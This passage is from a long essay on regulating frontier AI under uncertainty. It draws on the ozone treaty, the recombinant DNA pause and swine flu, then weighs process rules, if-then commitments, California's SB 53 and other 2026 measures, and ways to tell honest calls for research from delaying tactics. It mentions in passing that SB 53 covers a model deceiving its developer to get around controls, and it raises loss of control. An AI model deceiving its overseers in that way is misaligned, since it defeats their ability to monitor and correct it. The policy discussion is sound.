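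The original treaty was too weak, because a 50% cut would have let chlorine keep building up. It succeeded because governments could tighten it as they learned more, and because substitutes proved cheaper than many companies had feared. Even with early action, scientists don't expect ozone over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s, because CFCs last so long.

### Genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was.

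In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or add DNA from animal viruses. Most other work could continue, and scientists appear to have respected the request.

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with precautions. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be. For the riskier work, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and they continued to postpone a few experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, made these principles conditions of its grants.

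The pause gave scientists time to agree on precautions. They collected almost all the data about the danger later, while those precautions were in force. They found that the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* did not readily colonise human intestines. NIH scientists also put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax its rules at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions.

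The rules did slow some research. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. A rival team in California built its DNA chemically, which the rules did not cover, and produced human insulin first. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter but later considered the pause a mistake. With hindsight the fears were exaggerated, but the scientists could not have known that in 1974, and working out how to proceed was worth a seven-month delay.

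### Swine flu

In January 1976, a new strain of flu made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that experts had always seen a new strain lead to a major epidemic. Popular theories about flu cycles also predicted one. In March, President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

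One member of the government's advisory committee suggested producing the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Officials feared that vaccinating people would then take too long. In 1957, people had received only about a quarter of the available doses before large outbreaks began. But according to the minutes, the committee never properly discussed the idea. Researchers in England later gave the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms.

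The epidemic never came. Health workers had vaccinated about 40 million people by December, when the government stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis. It had affected between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 vaccinated people, which would mean 200–400 cases. The programme cost about $125 million, and the lawsuits that followed cost about $100 million more.

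Even so, it may have been reasonable to order the vaccine. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. A vaccine that could prevent all of a similar loss was worth $135 million if the chance of an epidemic was above about 3.5%. If we include the later legal costs and assume the vaccine would have prevented only half the loss, the break-even probability rises to about 11.5%. Given what experts believed about flu in March, they could reasonably have put the chance higher than that.

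By the autumn the virus had not spread, so the case for vaccinating people was weaker. Storing the vaccine at that point would have avoided most of the side effects and kept much of the protection. Hansen and Tickner do not think the original decision was obviously wrong, but they conclude that officials should have been more open to dissent.

### How many alarms are false?

Hansen and Tickner classify only four of 88 alleged false alarms as genuine, including swine flu. The European Environment Agency published their study in 2013. An earlier version, by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, appeared in 2007 as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*.

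They gathered cases that other writers, many of them critics of regulation, had called overreactions. They looked first for a scientific review by an international body, then for one by a national agency, and finally for journal studies. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose it.

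| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unclear | 32 |
| No government had regulated the activity | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the possible harms | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The other false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, a long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and extra planting of American corn in 1971 to make up for a blight that did less damage than expected.

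The false-alarm rate could be much higher than four out of 88, or just under 5%, because 32 cases are unclear. Together with the 28 real risks and four false alarms, they make 64 cases. False alarms would make up 6% of these if every unclear risk turned out to be real, but 56% if none did, assuming that governments had acted in all of them.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the earlier version's criteria could classify nonexistent risks as real. For example, that version treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as the true values. A real risk may also be too small to justify the rule against it. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as real because it harmed some sensitive forests, but this does not show that the controls were worth their cost.

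On the other hand, a list of alleged overreactions should contain more false alarms than a random sample of regulations. The study is therefore good evidence that critics were too quick to call many rules needless, but much weaker evidence for its broader conclusion that "fear of false positives is misplaced".

A list drawn up for another purpose contained many more mistaken warnings. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, published in Resources, reviews a book by Alan Mazur, who examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971. An earlier researcher had chosen them for a book published in 1977, when it was still unclear whether many of the warnings were valid. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. With so few cases, the underlying share of valid warnings could be from about 41% to 74%.

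Mazur counted warnings, while Hansen and Tickner counted government actions, so their figures are not directly comparable. Mazur also found that warnings from normal research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from officials or campaigners. Hype from sources or journalists made no difference to how often warnings were right.

### The costs that histories leave out

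People write histories of lead and tobacco because those cases ended badly. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's collection, published in 2001, included only cases where governments acted too late. Its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

The agency argues that politicians tend to notice the costs of prevention more than the harm from inaction. A company can state what a new filter costs, while nobody yet knows whom pollution will make ill in 20 years. But regulation also does harm that is hard to see. If a rule prevents a company from developing a useful drug, nobody can name the patients the drug would have cured.

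Nuclear power shows how hard these harms are to measure. Some critics say that fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island stopped the construction of new American plants and left the country dependent on fossil fuels, which also kill people. Hansen and Tickner answer that the main reasons were economic, since utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 nuclear projects by late 1975. That weakens the argument about the accident, but safety rules were raising construction costs before 1979, so regulation could still be responsible for some of the decline.

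### What carries over to AI

The most successful early measures were narrow. Companies could still sell CFC-free sprays, and biologists could do most of their experiments during the pause. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is also narrow, because it doesn't affect most uses of an AI model. A halt to all frontier AI development is much broader and has no close substitute, so the good results of the spray ban are weak evidence for such a halt.

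The successful rules were also easy to adjust. NIH relaxed its rules as evidence came in, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol. AI rules could work the same way, but they would need much more frequent reviews. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it would double once or twice during a pause as long as the one on recombinant DNA, and 17 to 30 times over the ten years that the acid rain programme lasted.

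Biologists could also build up evidence about bacteria that stayed much the same. A laboratory strain that did not colonise human intestines in 1977 was unlikely to do so in 1980. AI developers, however, replace their models within months, and a new model may be able to do things the last one couldn't. Regulators who relax a rule because one model proved safe would therefore have to review that decision for the next model.

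In the disputes over lead and tobacco, the companies that sold the product controlled much of the research on it. AI companies disclose more about possible dangers than the cigarette companies did, and Anthropic let METR examine internal data, but the developers still decide how much outsiders can see. Publicly funded long-term monitoring, which Howell and colleagues asked for in 1926 for leaded gasoline, would make researchers less dependent on AI companies only if the researchers also had a right to the companies' data.

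Someone also has to enforce the rules. NIH could withhold grants, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Frontier AI has few developers, which makes an agreement easier to monitor, but they don't depend on research grants and are competing for an enormous market. An international agreement on AI would need its own way to stop countries from gaining by staying out.

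People survived even the worst of the earlier mistakes and could correct them. A mistake that killed everyone would have left no historian to record it, so the share of past alarms that proved false is a poor guide to the chance of an AI catastrophe. The ozone treaty is the best precedent for acting before anyone has seen the harm, but its negotiators had forecasts of the damage and a mechanism that chemists had tested. AI researchers have neither an agreed model of loss of control nor reliable forecasts of it. They are closer to the biologists of 1974, who had plausible fears and no good estimate of the danger. The biologists accepted a short pause and stricter laboratory rules on that basis, but few would have accepted a ten-year ban.

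## What rules can be justified while the research is done?

The biologists of the 1970s collected most of their evidence after the pause, while strict laboratory rules were in force. Health services routinely make similar arrangements. When the evidence for a new treatment is promising but thin, they can let doctors use it while research continues, or only as part of the research.

In England, a public body called NICE decides which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should fund. *When Does NICE Recommend the Use of Health Technologies* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013) describes two options between approving a treatment and rejecting it. "Approval with research" makes the treatment routinely available while researchers keep studying it. "Only in research" means the NHS pays for the treatment only for patients in a suitable study.

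*Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012) gives NICE seven questions for choosing between these options. Some are familiar, such as whether the treatment seems worth its cost and whether more research is worthwhile. Others include whether the research can still happen after approval, whether approval commits money that the NHS can't get back, and whether other uncertainties, such as the treatment's future price, will be resolved over time.

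Approving a treatment can prevent research that is still needed. A manufacturer with an approved product has little reason to run another trial, and doctors may think it unethical to deny half the patients in a study a treatment that the NHS already offers. So it may be right to offer a treatment only in research studies, even if it looks worth its cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients a year could have a new treatment over ten years. It has a 60% chance of giving each patient 2 units of health and a 40% chance of taking 2 away. Approving it permanently now would yield 4,000 units on average. A two-year study would show whether it works. If the NHS waits for the result, patients gain nothing for two years, but for the next eight they get the treatment only if it works, which yields 9,600 units on average. If the NHS can approve the treatment now, still run the study,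 and withdraw the treatment if it fails, patients gain another 800 units on average during the first two years.

| Situation | Approve, no research | Approve with research | Only in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is free to reverse | 4,000 | 10,400 | 9,600 |
| Approval uses up 3,000 units for good | 1,000 | 7,400 | 7,800 |
| Free to reverse, but a better treatment arrives after 2½ years | 1,000 | 1,400 | 600 |

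If research is impossible after approval, the middle option is unavailable. "Only in research" is then best in the first two rows, and immediate approval is best in the third.

### The same choice for an AI model

Researchers can usually keep testing an AI model after its release, and they can learn some things only then. *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) gives examples from medicine, including rare side effects and long-term results. The equivalents for AI are unusual kinds of misuse and changes in how people work or learn. But a developer has less reason to give outside testers good access once it has released its model, so a government should agree on that access with the developer before release.

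Approval with research is reasonable for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still withdraw it. Research on the dangers of publishing a model for download should come before its release, even if researchers could also do it afterwards.

The closest thing to "only in research" is a limited release, like the one Anthropic gave its Mythos model in April 2026. To make that release a proper study, Anthropic would have had to choose a question and a comparison group in advance. Restricting access also does irreversible harm. Claxton and colleagues point out that some patients may die before a study is finished. Similarly, companies without access to a model may suffer attacks that it could have helped them prevent.

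Timing is a bigger problem for AI than for medicine, because developers replace their models within months. A long study of one model is therefore a poor reason to hold that model back (see the last row of the table). The study can still be worth doing if its results will apply to later models.

Enforcement was also a problem in medicine. Claxton and colleagues found that NICE had no credible way to make manufacturers do the research they had promised, because nobody thought it ethical to withdraw a treatment over a study that had not been done. A government would face much the same difficulty with an AI model that millions of people use at work, so it needs a milder penalty that it would be willing to impose, such as a fine or a delay to the developer's next release.

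Since 2005, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has covered certain treatments only for patients who take part in clinical studies, according to *Research Derived From Medicare’s Coverage With Evidence Development Program*. *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* reports that European schemes also consider whether the findings could change the decision to pay.

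A predictable policy can lead companies to gather evidence before they apply for approval. If manufacturers know that NICE will restrict a poorly tested treatment, they can accept the restriction, lower the price or run the trial earlier. An AI developer facing a similar policy could accept a limited release, add safeguards or test the model sooner.

### When ignorance supports a rule

Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one, because a limit on what developers do may be expensive and aimed at the wrong danger. But the same lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing evidence. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule.

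They apply this to rules that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, which is a serious problem if the rule forbids a release. If the rule only requires developers to register their models, the worst result is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for process rules, which fall into five groups.

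| Purpose | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Know what exists | Government AI institutes, registration of models, basic facts about each model, records of computing power |
| Look for dangers | Risk assessments by the developer and by independent assessors |
| Record the precautions | Plans to reduce risks, security measures, shutdown procedures |
| Learn from use | Monitoring after release, incident reports, labels on AI-generated content |
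| Keep the records honest | Access for officials and the public, comparison of developers' records in court, protection for whistleblowers |

By their count in February 2025, the European Union fully met nine of these objectives. The United States fully met only one, by setting up a government institute.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that process rules are enough. A report prevents harm only if somebody acts on it in time. If a catastrophe could come before the evidence does, legislators also have to consider a substantive rule, such as mandatory filters. Even a process rule imposes some burden, so legislators need some reason to suspect a danger before adopting one. In the earlier example, the reporting duty was worth having only if the chance of danger exceeded 0.5%.

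### Objections to process rules

Developers may object to the cost. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to even the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly says that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do. But if they already do it, the law will produce less new evidence, and its main benefits will be to cover companies that made no commitments and to stop the others from quietly dropping theirs.

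Another objection is that process rules lead to heavier ones. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only if the evidence persuades legislators, and they see no reason to protect a democracy from information. That is a good reply if the evidence is balanced, but incident reports record the attacks that a model assisted and not the ones it helped prevent. Legislators who want to judge a model fairly should also ask for evidence of its benefits.

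The hardest objection to answer is that process rules produce paperwork instead of knowledge. If a careful developer and a careless one would file the same reassuring report, the report is useless for deciding what to do about either. Casper and colleagues agree that records need outside scrutiny. They also note that lawyers advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a company can lose a lawsuit over an engineer's worried email. Under a duty to record dangers, companies can't write nothing, but it takes an inspector or a whistleblower to find out what they left out.

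### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific protective step if a specific finding appears. It lets people who disagree about the likelihood of a danger agree on what to do if the danger becomes apparent. It also gives the research a purpose, because everyone knows which result would change the decision.

Anthropic, for example, has committed to strengthening its security and monitoring if AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. The test is an estimate of how fast its models are improving and how much of that is due to AI.

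This trigger is less precise than it sounds, because METR could not say for certain whether Anthropic's pace had doubled by October 2026. Anthropic had reached the trigger if a doubling only has to be plausible, but not if it has to be nearly certain. The answer also depends on whether the whole speed-up counts or only the part due to AI. A good commitment settles such questions beforehand, including what happens if the test is inconclusive. If the response is not very burdensome, a sensible rule is to act unless the test rules out the danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

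A developer can also change a trigger after reaching it. It may have a good reason, such as discovering that the test measured the wrong thing. But by then it also knows how expensive the response will be, and may be changing the trigger just to avoid that expense. Outsiders can judge the change better if the developer has to publish its reasons first and carry out the original response in the meantime.

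A commitment is also worthless if nobody looks for the trigger. It should say who will run the test, and how often.

### California's law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. In the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish information about their systems and others independently check their safety claims. Given how little is known, they also recommended policies that generate evidence for later decisions.

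A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how they would respond. This gives if-then commitments some legal force, although each developer still chooses its own triggers.

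SB 53 produces several kinds of evidence. Large developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The public doesn't see those summaries, but they could be the most useful, since the strongest models are often available only to their developers. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers.

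If a developer significantly changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. That makes it harder to change a trigger secretly, but the developer can still do so, and the public may not find out until weeks later.

The law's biggest weakness as a source of evidence is its narrow definition of an incident. Developers usually have to report the theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, only if it leads to death or injury. There is an exception for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls outside a test, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Near misses are more common than disasters, so excluding most of them deprives researchers of much of what they could learn.

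Checking whether companies comply is another weak point. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to do this, so officials would have to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California has since passed two more laws, which set up a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

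Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more favourable and call SB 53 a critical first step. They still want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents. Their verdict is not entirely independent, because Scott Singer was a lead writer of both their report and the one that inspired the law. But some support comes from a different part of the political spectrum. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

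### Other rules in late 2026

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. An amendment signed in March 2026 made it closely match California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026, notes that RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but does not protect whistleblowers.

Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring independent audits of AI companies' safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction required at the time (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). The audits are annual and check whether large developers comply with the law, according to KPMG's *State AI safety laws*. They should show whether a company follows its own plan, but may not show much about whether the plan is any good.

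The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models than any American state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The European rules could therefore produce evidence about dangers that the state laws don't cover.

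The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary too. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

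In December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they settle the standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common auditor or test method, so one company's audit may not be comparable with another's. The auditors report to the board committee, and legislators will learn little from them unless the companies publish the results.

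| Measure | Legal status | Outside check | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law, signed September 2025 | Optional, but developers must disclose its extent | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, amended March 2026 | Optional | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, signed July 2026 | Annual independent audit | Required |
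| EU code of practice | Voluntary, linked to a binding law | Not required by the AI Act itself | Deadline depends on severity |
| White House accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Promised | Not among its four layers |

CSIS found that the strictest American state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Most of these measures are process rules, perhaps only because those were what legislators could get passed, so their prevalence is not evidence that process rules are sufficient.

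### Rules that expect to change

*How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, 2026) rejects the idea that governments must choose between acting too early and acting too late. They would face that choice only if they had a single chance to regulate. Governments can change their rules as they learn, and the paper treats such changes as a normal part of regulation rather than an embarrassment.

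When steam trains were new, officials worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the much greater danger of exploding boilers. A government that regulates AI now may make a similar mistake, so it should keep collecting evidence about dangers its rules don't cover. But waiting to regulate also has risks, because the technology will spread in the meantime.

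Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser acknowledge that old rules tend to survive even when the evidence changes, because agreement is often hard to reach and institutions prefer stability. Governments can also revise a rule for reasons unrelated to evidence. When the European Commission announced in 2025 that it would revise the AI Act, which was not yet fully in force, observers suspected American pressure. Legislators can make such revisions easier to detect by stating in the original law which findings should lead to a stricter rule and which to a looser one. The adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied is a theoretical version of this idea.

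Legislators can force a decision on a rule by giving it an expiry date, or they can schedule a review. If they can't agree on what to do when the date arrives, a rule with an expiry date lapses, while a rule due for review stays in force.

In the earlier example, a rule costs 10 units, dangerous models would do 1,000 units of harm, and a perfect study takes a quarter of the period. Suppose the legislature has a one-in-three chance of being deadlocked when the results arrive. At a 2% chance of danger, an expiry date adds about 5 units to the expected loss, because the protection may lapse when people need it. A scheduled review adds only about 2.5, because legislators may keep a rule that nobody needs. At a 0.5% chance of danger, the expiry date adds about 1.2 units and the review about 2.5. The two options are equally good at 1%, the break-even probability.

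An expiry date suits a burdensome restriction with weak evidence behind it, such as a ban on development. A light reporting duty should continue until somebody makes a case against it. Both need frequent review because AI models change quickly.

### Could insurance do the job instead?

Some people would rather make developers pay for the harm they cause and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would charge careless developers more, and could adjust premiums every year without waiting for a legislature. They would also have a reason to pay for research, because an insurer that understands the risks can set more accurate prices.

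Liability insurance for AI developers could work well for scams and ordinary cyberattacks, which are common enough for insurers to collect data on losses. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it has, and nobody could collect compensation after human extinction. Suppose a developer and its insurer could pay $500 billion between them, and a catastrophe with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the developer and its insurer would bear only $0.5 billion of it, so they would have a financial reason to take only a twentieth of the danger into account.

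Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on. They could use invented scenarios, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, but they would still need to know how a developer's models behave in tests and which incidents have already happened. So a government that relied on insurance would still need some process rules to make developers share that information.

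## How can an honest call for research be told from a delaying tactic?

People who oppose new AI rules often argue that the evidence is still too weak to act on. Casper and colleagues made a quiz of three quotations that urge lawmakers not to act yet, with the subject of each blanked out. Without the missing words, it is hard to tell which is about tobacco, which is about climate change, and which is about AI. The tobacco quotation is from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress, the climate quotation is from a 1990 paper that opposed action, and the AI quotation is from a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill.

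The quiz is a warning that the AI debate may be repeating old delays. But a statement that was misleading about tobacco in 1965, when the evidence was strong, can be accurate about a danger researchers have barely studied.

### When disagreement harms knowledge

Disagreement usually helps science, even when the critics are wrong, because it makes other scientists improve their arguments. In *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, the philosophers Biddle and Leuschner (2015) tried to identify disagreement that instead slows research down, either by making scientists answer the same bad objections repeatedly or by making them afraid to study a topic.

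Biddle and Leuschner's main example is the attack on a graph of past temperatures that the climate scientist Michael Mann and two colleagues published in 1998. According to Biddle and Leuschner, other scientists quickly showed that the two critics' papers attacking the graph were badly flawed. In 2005, Congressman Joe Barton still cited press coverage of the attacks and demanded Mann's funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton couldn't compel an answer, but Mann felt he had to respond, which took a lot of his research time and required legal advice. So a demand for more information can hold up research.

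Biddle and Leuschner conclude that disagreement with a hypothesis, such as "this chemical is harmful", damages knowledge if all of the following are true:

- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The research behind the objection breaks the field's established standards.
- That research protects producers from false alarms by accepting a greater risk of missing a danger to the public.
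- The costs of the two errors fall largely on different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles the hormone oestrogen, is one example. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Some of the industry's researchers used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen. That choice made a false alarm less likely and a missed danger more likely, and it went against expert advice to choose animals that respond to the kind of chemical being tested.

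The severity condition exists because bad research does little damage if nobody has a stake in it. Physicists could ignore a poor paper against Einstein's theory of relativity, because it would not lead politicians to summon them to hearings.

### Criteria that also catch honest critics

The philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that the usual criteria for identifying bad dissent are flawed. According to Furman's review of the book, their central objection is that any such criteria risk excluding useful criticism too.

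The condition about standards can be hard to apply because scientists often disagree about whether someone has broken a rule or applied it correctly, and about whether a pattern in the data is signal or noise. An honest critic with a better method may therefore seem at first to be breaking the rules.

The criteria can also miss harmful dissent. Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), recounts the objection that people who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who question the safety of childhood vaccines, threaten drug companies' profits instead of protecting them. These cases make the criteria much less useful, though they do not strictly refute Biddle and Leuschner, who never claimed that the criteria covered every kind of harmful dissent.

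A campaign that exaggerated the dangers of AI would resemble the one against vaccines, because it would accept false alarms that harm producers. The criteria could never flag such a campaign, however bad its research was, so they are unsuitable for judging both sides of the AI debate.

Miller proposes replacing the conditions about producers with a broader requirement that the risks of error be fairly distributed. He also wants a legitimate process for producing the dissenting view and using it in policy, and a standard of evidence that doesn't rule out a particular result in advance. To illustrate a breach of the last requirement, he describes an industry researcher who fed ladybirds maize genetically modified to kill rootworms. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds had died. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the maize was safe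 for them.

The philosophers also disagree about what to do once harmful dissent has been identified. De Melo-Martín and Intemann's earlier paper *Who's Afraid of Dissent?* calls targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous". Leuschner's *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?* accepts that people might wrongly disqualify honest critics, but replies that somebody still has to expose manufactured doubt. Both can be right, since exposing how a study was funded or designed does not require silencing anyone.

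None of these accounts fits the AI debate well, because they assume a field with accepted standards and a hypothesis that most experts support, and research on catastrophic AI risk has neither. Most calls to wait also contain no new study with methods to check. It is more useful to examine the request itself.

### An interest is a reason to check

Biddle and Leuschner reject the simplest test, which is to ask who benefits. They discuss a case in which the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted a major climate report. They worry that the offer would attract poor research, but they don't think wanting a particular result is wrong in itself. Scientists often hope for one, and the desire for money or fame can lead them to try ideas that others have neglected. It is also very hard to prove that someone has no other motive.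 *On epistemically detrimental dissent* similarly argues that a political or financial agenda is neither necessary nor sufficient for harmful dissent, and that the main problem is skewed research combined with effective publicity.

A ban on experts with financial interests would exclude many people on every side. Furman notes that a leading defender of vaccine safety had investments in the vaccine industry, and a former chair of the IPCC had them in alternative energy. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money.

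A stake in the outcome makes a person's opinion less informative. Suppose an investor would oppose 95% of bad AI rules and 90% of good ones. If you thought a rule was equally likely to be good or bad, the investor's opposition should raise your estimate of the chance that it is bad from 50% to only about 51%. The investor's support would be stronger evidence, raising the chance that the rule is good from 50% to about 67%.

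These numbers apply only to the investor's opinion. If the investor also says that the bill defines "developer" so broadly that it covers students, anyone can check that by reading the bill. The investor's interest doesn't change what the bill says, but it is a reason to check the claim and to ask what the investor left out.

People who warn about AI can have interests too. Hiscott mentions the cynical view that company leaders stress the dangers to look like the only people who can manage them. A developer might also support a rule because it would cost smaller rivals more. An AI company's support for a rule is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the rule could only hurt the company.

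### Questions to ask about the call

The AI publication Transformer proposed a better test in 2024, when calls for "evidence-based" AI policy had suddenly become common. It argued that people who sincerely want such a policy should say which concrete findings would justify action. The same idea can be extended to other parts of a call for research:

- **The question.** What should the researchers find out?
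- **The result.** Which finding would change the speaker's mind?
- **The date.** When will people decide, using whatever evidence they have by then?
- **Money and access.** Who will pay, and will researchers be able to examine the models and data they need?
- **The interim measure.** Which rule, or absence of a rule, should apply until then?
- **The same standard.** Does the speaker ask for equally careful evidence when a claim supports their own side?
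- **A fixed bar.** Once the evidence arrives, does the speaker accept it or ask for something else?

Applying the same standard to both sides means that people who dismiss forecasts of harm from AI as speculative should not rely on speculative forecasts of harm from regulation. It does not mean requiring the same probability of harm from each, because a small chance of danger can justify a rule that imposes little burden.

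A call can fail these tests for innocent reasons. A newspaper essay has little room for details, and an open letter has to suit many signatories. A call can also pass most of the tests and still be a delaying tactic, for instance if its author picks a question that no study could answer by the stated date. The tests are most useful for deciding what to ask the author next. Someone who wants the research will usually be glad to discuss the details, while someone who only wants the delay has a reason to keep them vague.

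### Newsom and SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write plans for preventing catastrophes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit these plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They would also have needed a way to switch those models off. Transformer points out that the bill let companies decide what the plans contained, so it mainly regulated process, though it also imposed liability.

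Lofgren and her colleagues objected that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. That was a fair description of the evidence in 2024. But they also warned that the bill could unintentionally harm American competitiveness. Since the bill was not in force, this harm was also hypothetical and needed the same scrutiny.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California must not wait for a catastrophe, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in risky settings. He wanted a solution based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

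In the message, Newsom names a broad question and some research already under way, including federal guidance on national security risks and state studies of threats to infrastructure. He also cites more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days, which are a partial interim measure. But he doesn't say which finding would lead him to sign a law on catastrophic risk, or when he would decide. And he gives no evidence for his point about smaller models, which, if correct, was a reason to extend the bill rather than to have no law.

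Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected the suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a statement from the California State Senate, he said the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that voluntary commitments rarely work well for the public. The lack of binding rules was the weakest part of Newsom's position, because it left each developer to decide what to do about catastrophic risk in the meantime.

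Newsom's later conduct was better than his message. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he announced the analysis along with the veto and was working on it with computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts. The experts delivered their report, and he signed SB 53 within a year of the veto.

SB 53 also applies only to very large models, even though Newsom had said that a similar limit in SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security. He may have lowered his standards. More charitably, he may have accepted the limit because SB 53 has lighter duties, and a crude threshold does less damage when a law mainly requires disclosure. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if Newsom had said in 2024 that he would accept a size threshold for a reporting law but not for one with the liability in SB 1047.

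### Casado's marginal risk

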